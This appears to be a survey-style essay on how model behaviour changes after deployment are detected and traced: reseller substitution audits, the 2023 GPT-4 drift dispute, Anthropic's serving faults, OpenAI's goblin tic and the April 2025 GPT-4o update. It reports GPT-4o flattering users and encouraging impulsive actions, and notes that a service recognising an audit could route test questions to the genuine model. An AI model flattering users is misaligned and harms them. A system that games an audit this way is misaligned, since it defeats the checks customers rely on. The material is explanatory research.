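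Some of the differences were large. Measured by the distance D, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers. In three published examples, its version continued a book reference with the same publisher and year every time. A host could produce this pattern with the correct weights by using a lower temperature than the one requested, so the large distance doesn't mean that Perplexity had swapped the model.

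The audit is more than two years old and is weak evidence about those companies today, but newer work finds the same kind of variation. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared hosts of Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's raised an alarm. The hosts differed so consistently that the researchers could identify the host from a set of answers. When another host, Parasail, triggered an alarm in December, its staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

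Resellers have a financial incentive to substitute a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests, and found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of many known models and names the closest match. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was not the model the service claimed to offer.

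Zhang and colleagues also ran the tool on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones had a substituted model. It wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints without a substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions. Errors at those rates could explain one or two of the 11 failures out of 24, but not all 11.

The same audit shows that checking a model's identity and checking its performance can lead to different conclusions. At all three resellers, the closest match for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 83.82% through Google. The cause is unknown. Another endpoint, sold as GPT-4o mini, most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A customer who tested that endpoint on a set of hard science questions would probably not have noticed, because the two models score within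 2 percentage points of each other. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o mini scores 14.44% and Qwen 3.33%.

A later audit, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tests for substitution differently, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints, though 16 tests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. On six real platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed the test.

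Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask an endpoint to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*). Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, so the frequencies of its choices can identify it. Five questions, each asked 50 times, were enough to separate nearly all pairs among 16 recent models. Each audit cost less than 5 cents for the four models they priced.

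Miao and colleagues also consider a service that sends only some of its requests to a substitute. If it does so for a share π of requests, each choice should appear with probability

(1 − π) × (its probability under the claimed model) + π × (its probability under the substitute).

The auditor looks for the substitute and the value of π that best fit the answers. In simulations, the typical error in π was at most about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and less than 2 points with 500. The method works only if the service treats test questions like ordinary ones. A reseller that recognises an audit could send the test questions to the genuine model.

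### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A statistical difference between two sets of answers isn't enough to determine whether the model got worse. The best-known argument about this began in July 2023, when many users believed GPT-4 was getting worse.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks. OpenAI offered these versions under separate names, so the researchers already knew there had been a change and only had to find out what it was. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the figures spread quickly as proof of decline.

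In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%. They tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". On their reading, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

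They had a similar objection to the coding test. Chen and colleagues had checked whether the model's output would run as it stood, but not whether the code was correct. The June version tended to add text around its code, so its output failed even if the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version called 98.7% of all the numbers non-prime. The March version did better on this set than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because the two teams chose different non-primes. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, which included many numbers that were even or ended in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which removed the easy cases.

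So the March version could do something that the June version didn't do under the same prompt, even if it wasn't a full test for primes. Chen and colleagues traced much of the fall to whether GPT-4 followed the prompt's request to think step by step. In March it wrote out its steps, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped them, and its answers averaged about 4. Without that request in the prompt, the fall was much smaller, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

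The format of an answer could also hide a correct result. In March, GPT-3.5 often wrote "No" first, then reasoned through the problem and concluded that the number was prime. The scoring counted only the "No". In June it put its reasoning first, and its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the study shows a change in behaviour but no loss of capability, which is what a model can do under a suitable prompt. The later figures are consistent with this conclusion but don't prove it, because nobody showed that a better prompt would restore the June version's accuracy. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

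A change in behaviour still matters to a study of character. Users notice when a model stops explaining its reasoning on request. But the prime-number score measured that change poorly, because it depended so heavily on which numbers were in the test. Average answer length and the share of answers with written steps would have measured it directly.

### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from any of these tests means either that the distribution of the endpoint's answers to the test prompts has changed or that the alarm is a rare false one due to chance. Even a same-day comparison can't separate the effect of the model version from that of the host.

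Miao and colleagues show that a host can easily cause an alarm without changing the weights. They audited four models while altering the settings around them. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer directly, or made any of three similar changes to its instructions, the audit rejected the unchanged model at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive, and the audit rejected it at most 31% of the time under minor changes, such as a system prompt that called it a helpful assistant.

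Fine-tuning can change a model's outputs even on prompts unrelated to the training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Almost any prompt will therefore do for checking whether a model has changed, but the prompt that shows a change gives little clue to what the training was about.

The size of a difference also doesn't show how much it matters. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a coding task, the distance D between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. A change in the probability of the first token after "x" is even weaker evidence of whether an assistant still responds to a user's worries.

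A long period without alarms can be more informative than an alarm. New weights, a new hidden system prompt or new serving software would normally change the log-probabilities. If these stay steady for a month while users of the chat app complain of curtness, the cause is probably something the endpoint doesn't share with the app, such as the app's own prompt or the users' tasks. However, this monitoring can miss small LoRA updates, changes that affect only later tokens, and changes on services that treat test requests differently.

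Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that can prompt a fuller investigation. That investigation requires the earlier model's answers to questions about character, such as how it handles a worried user. The tester must collect these answers in advance, because the earlier model may no longer be available once the check detects a change.

### What version pinning guarantees

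Many providers offer a model under both a general name and a dated one. The provider can switch the general name to a newer version at any time. Requesting the dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is called pinning the version.

Pinning a model version prevents a common surprise, in which a general model name starts pointing to a new version. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under a general name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the tests. Because the name could have pointed to a new version, the result can't show whether one version drifted or another replaced it. Pinned endpoints can be very steady. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025.

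A pinned name is only the provider's promise about which weights it will use. A request for a specific version may still reach a different model, as when Together AI redirected requests for the Mistral model, with a public notice. Even if the weights stay the same, the provider can change the numerical precision, the hardware, the serving software or any text it adds to the prompt. Faults in serving can also degrade answers while the name stays the same, as they did at Anthropic. The customer's own scaffold and prompts can change too.

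The promise also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the version available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, note that both GPT-3.5 versions in the 2023 study are now gone, so nobody can repeat that part of it. They argue that to do reliable research on a closed model, researchers would need to be able to choose an exact version, have lasting access to old versions and have some assurance that the provider will keep to both. They know of no closed provider that offers all three.

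A tester who downloads public weights and runs them on their own machine has a much firmer guarantee that the weights will stay the same for as long as they keep the file. They can also record the software, the hardware and the full prompt. This gives them a fixed reference for judging any host that offers the same model. For closed models, only the developer can make that comparison.

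## How developers traced reported changes to their causes

Developers can make comparisons that outsiders can't because they know which weights their servers are running and when each product changed, and they can restore an old version to see whether a problem goes away. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of using this access to investigate complaints. Anthropic twice found the causes outside the weights, while OpenAI traced a tendency to mention goblins and a sudden increase in flattery to training.

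### Three server faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic offered its Claude models through its own API (an interface that lets other programs send text to a model) and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models ran on three kinds of chip. Anthropic aimed for equally good answers on all of them, but three overlapping faults prevented this.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share never rose above 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two people using the same model could therefore have very different experiences depending on which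 company they reached it through.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 16% of requests went astray and the system routed each message independently, 97% of 20-message conversations would include at least one message to the wrong server, with an average of about three per conversation. If follow-ups always returned to the first server, 16% of the conversations would use the wrong server throughout and the rest would never use it. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

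Sticky routing kept sending a user's requests to the same kind of server, which gave some users a consistent but false picture of the model. Someone who got a poor bug fix, summary and email from a faulty server in one conversation would naturally blame the model, while a colleague on a working server would be just as sure that it was fine. Twenty answers from the same server are closer to one observation of the model than to twenty, so a permutation test that treated them as independent would give far too small a p-value. The user would have learned more by starting new conversations, ideally on another host, than by asking further questions in the same one.

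Another fault began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's own servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September. Neither cloud service had this fault.

The remaining fault was in the step that picks each token. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method had a bug that sometimes produced completely wrong results, but a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but they had fixed a separate mismatch in numerical precision. After that, the same prompt could work once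 and fail the next time, depending on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns this bug. Its engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the faulty operation on Google's TPU chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors, a difference that a language model's weights can't explain. Linking the bug to particular complaints was harder. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, but for Opus 3 the company had only user reports consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4, though it rolled back the code there too.

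Anthropic gives dates for the misrouting and the shares of requests affected, but reports no experiment that sent the same prompts to both types of server. Its evidence is the routing records and the timing. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day a change sent more traffic to the wrong servers, although staff did not make the connection at first.

Anthropic's routine tests had not detected the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a task correctly, and the test scores were too noisy to be much help. Each fault also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints together looked like random variation.

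### Three product changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become less intelligent and more forgetful. This time the problem affected only Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API and the software that runs its models were unaffected. Its account doesn't explicitly mention the models' weights, but the API offers the same models, so a change in their weights should have affected it too.

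The investigation found three changes in the products, each with its own dates.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| A bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster resumption of old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
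| The system prompt limited text between tool uses to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Less wordiness | Worse code |

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had done slightly worse than high effort but was much faster. Anthropic announced that medium was the new default and then made the setting easier to see, but most people didn't change it. Many of them therefore mistook the effects of the setting for those of the model.

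The reasoning bug changed the model's context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use its reasons for earlier edits. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session, but the faulty code cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had started a task, which a user could easily mistake for a careless character.

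Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the bug because their setup differed from customers'. The company was running an unrelated experiment on its internal servers, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers get.

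The brevity instruction needed a more careful test because it arrived on 16 April together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing Claude Code before and after that date would have measured the combined effect of new weights and a new prompt. Opus 4.7 also tended to be wordier than its predecessor, which is why the instruction was added.

Anthropic used a removal test, called an ablation. The tester runs a set of tasks with the full system prompt, deletes one line, and runs the same tasks again. The weights and tools also stay the same, so the difference in score estimates the line's effect when all the other lines are present. The tester then restores the line and deletes the next one. On one evaluation, these tests linked one instruction to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed it. Since the drop was the same for the older model, the new weights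 weren't needed to explain it.

A 3% drop is hard to detect. If a model completes 70% of its tasks and the true drop is 3 percentage points, a tester who makes about 1,900 attempts with each version of the prompt has only an even chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the tester checks each line of a 40-line prompt, about two harmless lines will appear to affect the results by chance. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were. The matching result on a second model makes chance a less likely explanation, but both results may come from the same tasks. Anthropic's tests over several weeks before the release had shown no drop.

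Removing one line at a time can also miss effects that depend on several lines. Anthropic found that the brevity instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both ask for short replies, deleting either one may change nothing because the other still applies. To find such effects, the tester has to delete lines in groups, and there are soon too many possible groups to test them all.

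### Goblins at OpenAI

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but OpenAI looked again a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise.

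This time it divided ChatGPT's responses by the personality users selected. One option, Nerdy, included a request for playful language in its system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

That suggested the Nerdy prompt caused the habit. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the prompt, which can't directly affect people who haven't selected it.

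OpenAI then examined the training. To teach the Nerdy personality, it had rewarded the model for answers in that style. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward favoured the outputs that mentioned the creatures. This explained why the model used the words under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present.

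To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model made these mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, mentions might go from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Nearly all of the increase in percentage points is under the Nerdy prompt, but both rates quadruple. The ratio is more useful here because a small absolute rise without the prompt is easy to miss, even though it means the habit has spread.

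Within each condition, the prompt stayed the same while the weights changed, so this comparison shows that the change came from the weights. It is weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward was responsible, since another part of the same training could have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without it. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, though. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that habits trained into small open models under one system prompt, including goblin mentions, tended to spread further when that prompt was closer to the model's default persona.

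OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Removing the prompt had taken away the conditions in which the habit was most common without removing the habit, so the drop alone would have seemed to confirm that the prompt was the cause.

OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which a model that has learned the habit produces text with goblins in it, and developers reuse some of that text for further training. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

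For GPT-5.5 itself, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that the instruction forbids mentioning any of the six creatures. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users can run their own removal test with the weights and the product unchanged. If the model starts mentioning goblins again, the habit is still in the weights and the instruction was only suppressing it.

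### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o's weights changed the model's character all at once. The updated model flattered its users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when it adjusted the model's default personality. Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin" but was much happier with OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

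In the longer account, OpenAI said that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Several kinds of tests missed the problem before the launch. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery.

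OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users while others keep the old one. This isolates the effect of new weights well, as long as OpenAI assigns people to the groups at random. The weak point was the choice of measures, because OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and people often like agreeable answers. Similar ratings had helped to train the update, so a favourable result could reflect the same agreeableness that OpenAI needed to detect.

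The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

A rollback tests a whole update by removing it. If the old version behaves well in the same product where the new one flattered people, something the update replaced caused the flattery. In this case, though, OpenAI had changed the system prompt a day earlier, so any improvement by Tuesday could have come from the prompt, the old weights or both. The start of the episode is clearer evidence that the update was the cause than the end is, because users saw the flattery when the new version arrived and OpenAI reports no change to the prompt before Sunday night.

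OpenAI could have separated the two causes by running the old and new weights with each of the two prompts on the same questions. Neither account includes such a comparison. The rollback also can't show which change in the update mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the update several times, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI concluded only that each change "may have played a part". It also found that a user's saved memories made the flattery worse in some cases, so the context could add to an effect of the weights.

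Most users had the flattering version for less than a week, but the change was still durable in the strict sense because the tendency was in the model's weights.

### The steps the investigations share

Anthropic and OpenAI relied on the same few steps, in different proportions.

| Investigation | Divide the traffic | Match dates to releases | Remove or restore a part | Reproduce the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
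| Claude server faults | By platform and model | Staff missed the link at first | Rolled back two faulty changes | One bug, in a short program |
| Claude Code | By product | Three changes on different dates | Reversed a default and tested prompt lines | The reasoning bug, after some delay |
| Goblins | By personality | Rises after GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 | Retired the Nerdy prompt | Staff met the habit again in GPT-5.5 |
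| GPT-4o | None reported | The flattery followed the April release | Restored the old version | None reported |

Dividing the traffic is usually the quickest step, and it narrows the search. It can mislead on its own because a trained habit may be far more common in one product than in the rest, as with the goblins. Matching dates works best when a company changes one thing at a time, but both companies often changed several at once.

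Removing a component is stronger evidence, but the timing of a fix can make it look more effective than it was. Companies tend to act when complaints are at their highest, and complaints often fall after a peak anyway. To check, engineers can switch the suspected cause on and off in copies of the system, without exposing customers to the fault again. If the behaviour appears and disappears with the suspected cause each time, a coincidence is very unlikely.

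The same steps don't always lead to a single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that began around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. The team found no single large fault and attributed the complaints to a combination of small problems and shifts in how the product behaved and how people used it.

The team upgraded the feedback command so that it could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. It also modelled how user retention varied with software version, operating system, time of day, chip type and other variables. Some older hardware seemed to perform slightly worse. Tests on each kind of chip showed the same pattern, and the team took that hardware out of service. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number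 of possible causes.

The team also looked at two unintended newline characters in the text sent to the model and at two months of prompt changes, and concluded that neither had made a difference. Tibo doesn't say how large a decline the team's tests could have missed, a figure Kaplan wants from anyone who reports finding no change.

Part of the decline came from long sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the window and continues from the summary. Over time, more sessions used this feature, and the team confirmed in tests that performance fell with each additional summary in a session. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex, and the model did better with simpler setups in the team's tests. The same weights could give worse results in October than in September because typical sessions had changed.

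The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in one example from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom closely resembles the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers, which appeared because Anthropic had misconfigured its servers. The Codex bug was instead in the software that forces the model's output into a required format. Because similar symptoms can have different causes, tracing the individual request is a more reliable way to find the cause than consulting a list of symptoms.

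### What a company's own investigation leaves open

In all of these cases, the company that investigated the fault was also responsible for it. Outsiders can't inspect the routing records, reward scores or internal test results, so they have to trust that the company looked in the right places and published what it found.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later pointed to changes it had made to reduce delays and token use. It did not publish the three causes until 23 April, more than a month after the complaints began. Some customers said they felt "gaslit" and didn't believe that Anthropic had fixed everything.

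Many people suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude because it was short of computing power. The company denied this, as it had in 2025, and no public evidence proves the suspicion. But Anthropic did deliberately lower the default reasoning effort, partly because this used fewer tokens. Customers can therefore be right that the product got worse even though Anthropic is truthful in saying that it did not degrade the model.

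Outsiders can check some of these claims. For example, someone who monitored the API through March and April 2026 could have tested Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected.

An explanation should also account for the size of a change. In the Claude Code episode, Anthropic reports a 3% drop from the brevity instruction, describes the decline from medium effort as slight, and gives no figure for the reasoning bug. Nolan cites the security company TrustedSec, which measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and task completion. The two figures measure different things, and TrustedSec's tasks may have been unusual. Still, Anthropic's account doesn't show that the three causes add up to the decline Claude Code's heaviest users experienced.

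### Who complains, and what they notice

User reports prompted most of these investigations, but they are a biased sample of what users experience, because people seldom report that an assistant is behaving as usual. At Anthropic, privacy rules also limit when engineers can look at unreported conversations, so they most easily see those that someone has already judged to be bad.

The number of complaints also depends on the number of users. If one user in a thousand complains each week, doubling the number of users doubles the complaints, even if the model hasn't changed. The Codex team noted that more people were using the product, and using it more often, during the weeks it investigated.

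Users' expectations can change too. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that people get used to what first felt magical and then start to notice flaws, which psychologists call habituation. Users can't distinguish this from a real decline by impression alone, but raters could by comparing saved old answers with new ones without knowing which are which.

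Detailed logs are better evidence than impressions, though they have problems too. VentureBeat reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool uses. She concluded that Claude had been reasoning much less since February, and that it was also stopping early more often and editing code before researching the problem.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied publicly as bcherny that Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from the interface, which also left the raw reasoning out of files stored on users' computers. An analysis of those files could therefore find less reasoning even if the model was doing just as much. He also acknowledged two real changes. From 9 February, the new Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort dropped to medium.

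Cherny's objection applies to the estimates of reasoning, but stopping early and editing too soon are visible in the logs even when the reasoning is hidden, so those measures are the stronger part of Laurenzo's case. The causes Anthropic later listed began on 4 March, so they don't explain a decline that was already under way in February. The switch to Opus 4.6 might explain it, and that explanation would involve both new weights and a new way of setting how long the model thinks.

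A benchmark result that spread widely in the same weeks was much weaker evidence. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat, the software researcher Paul Calcraft noticed that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, accuracy had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference seemed to come from a single answer that nobody had retested. By Anthropic's dates, the company had already reversed the effort setting and fixed the reasoning bug when BridgeMind posted the result, and it did not add the brevity instruction until four days later.

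Users noticed several of these problems before the companies' own tests detected them. User reports are biased and a poor measure of how common a fault is, but one well-described case is enough to show that it exists. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the causes in Claude Code. With such an example, unlike a thumbs-down, an engineer can test the old and new versions of each component in turn.

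## Experiments that vary the question, the task and the scaffold

Experimenters can keep a model's weights fixed and change only the questionnaire, the task or the scaffold. If a measured trait shifts as a result, a similar shift after an update is weak evidence that the model's character has changed. Testers can also compare the size of these shifts with the size of the shift after an update.

### Questionnaires and response bias

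Many testers measure a model's character with questionnaires written for people. The answers depend partly on the trait and partly on response bias, a tendency to lean towards one end of a scale or towards the option with a certain label, whatever the question is about.

Psychologists separate a trait from a bias toward agreeing by writing items in both directions. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing with it raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious person tends to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who says yes to everything agrees with both.

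Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models. They describe each answer x with the equation

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, so reverse-keying flips the effect of the trait but not of the bias. The average answer should therefore be θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. A tester can solve for θ and b from these two averages.

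Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, and averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. It agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool. Adding half the difference between the averages (0.2) to the midpoint gives a trait score of 3.2, close to neutral. The mean of the two averages is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so its bias toward agreeing is +1.0.

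Suppose an update removes the bias but leaves the trait unchanged. The averages become 3.2 and 2.8. Testers score a reverse-keyed item by subtracting the answer from 6, so that a high score always means more neuroticism. Their conclusion about the update then depends on which items they used.

| Items in the test | Score before | Score after | Apparent effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed only | 4.2 | 3.2 | The model is much calmer |
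| Reverse-keyed only | 2.2 | 3.2 | The model is much more anxious |
| Equal numbers of each | 3.2 | 3.2 | No change |

If a share p of the items are reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, and the bias b cancels only when p is one half. With one reverse-keyed item in five, the score in this example would fall from 3.8 to 3.2, and a tester could easily report, wrongly, that the update had made the model calmer. The new training did change the weights, and the change may last, but it affected how the model uses a rating scale and did not change its neuroticism.

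### How much of the difference between models is bias

Meyer and colleagues used 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured willingness to take risks, some through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, they had answers from 20,993 people on the personality items and 1,507 people on the risk measures.

People who agreed more with the forward-keyed personality items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones. The correlation between average agreement with the two kinds of item ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Among models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. If ρ is this correlation, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the combined variation in trait and bias, which is 81–90% between models and 9–16% between people.

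Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies that 78–87% of the variation comes from bias.

The 81–90% share of bias applies to differences between models, not to any one model's answer. The share would also be high if developers had trained all their models to have similar traits, but the models would then probably cluster at high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues instead found them clustered near the midpoint on every trait. They did not compare successive versions of one model, so bias could account for a larger or smaller share of a change after an update.

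The usual check on a questionnaire, Cronbach's alpha, does not catch the problem. It measures how consistently answers to different items rise and fall together, and approaches 1 when they do. The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a coherent trait, but fell to around zero on balanced instruments. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency was −0.95 for the models, compared with −0.41 for people. The models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten ways of putting the questions to them.

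Replacing questionnaires with behavioural tasks didn't help. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to answer B will appear to seek risk. Testers need to make the risky lottery option A half the time, just as questionnaires need reverse-keyed items.

More capable models had less bias but still had some. Ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, size made little difference.

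The bias was also fairly stable within each model, at least across questionnaires of the same kind, but its direction differed between models. It is therefore unlikely to be just noise or a general tendency to agree with people. It may itself be a disposition, though not one that users would recognise as character. A tester comparing two versions should report trait and bias separately, which requires only a balanced set of items and two subtractions.

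### What models report and what they do

A balanced questionnaire still measures only how a model describes itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether these descriptions predict behavior. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then gave them tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

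Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, when chance alone would give 50%. This comparison with people is a slightly unfair test, because a model's self-reports could predict its behaviour in a pattern that people don't share. The low share of significant links is stronger evidence that self-reports predict behaviour poorly, since it doesn't depend on models resembling people.

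Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. This instruction was easy to detect from the models' questionnaire answers, but mostly not from how often they gave in to the user. An update could have the same uneven effect, and a tester who relied on self-reports would then report a change of character that users never encountered. A model could just as well start giving in to every objection while still describing itself as independent.

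The gap may be narrower in newer models. The match with human patterns was near chance for small models and reached 82% for the largest Qwen model, the only one clearly above chance. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model, and all are now at least a year old.

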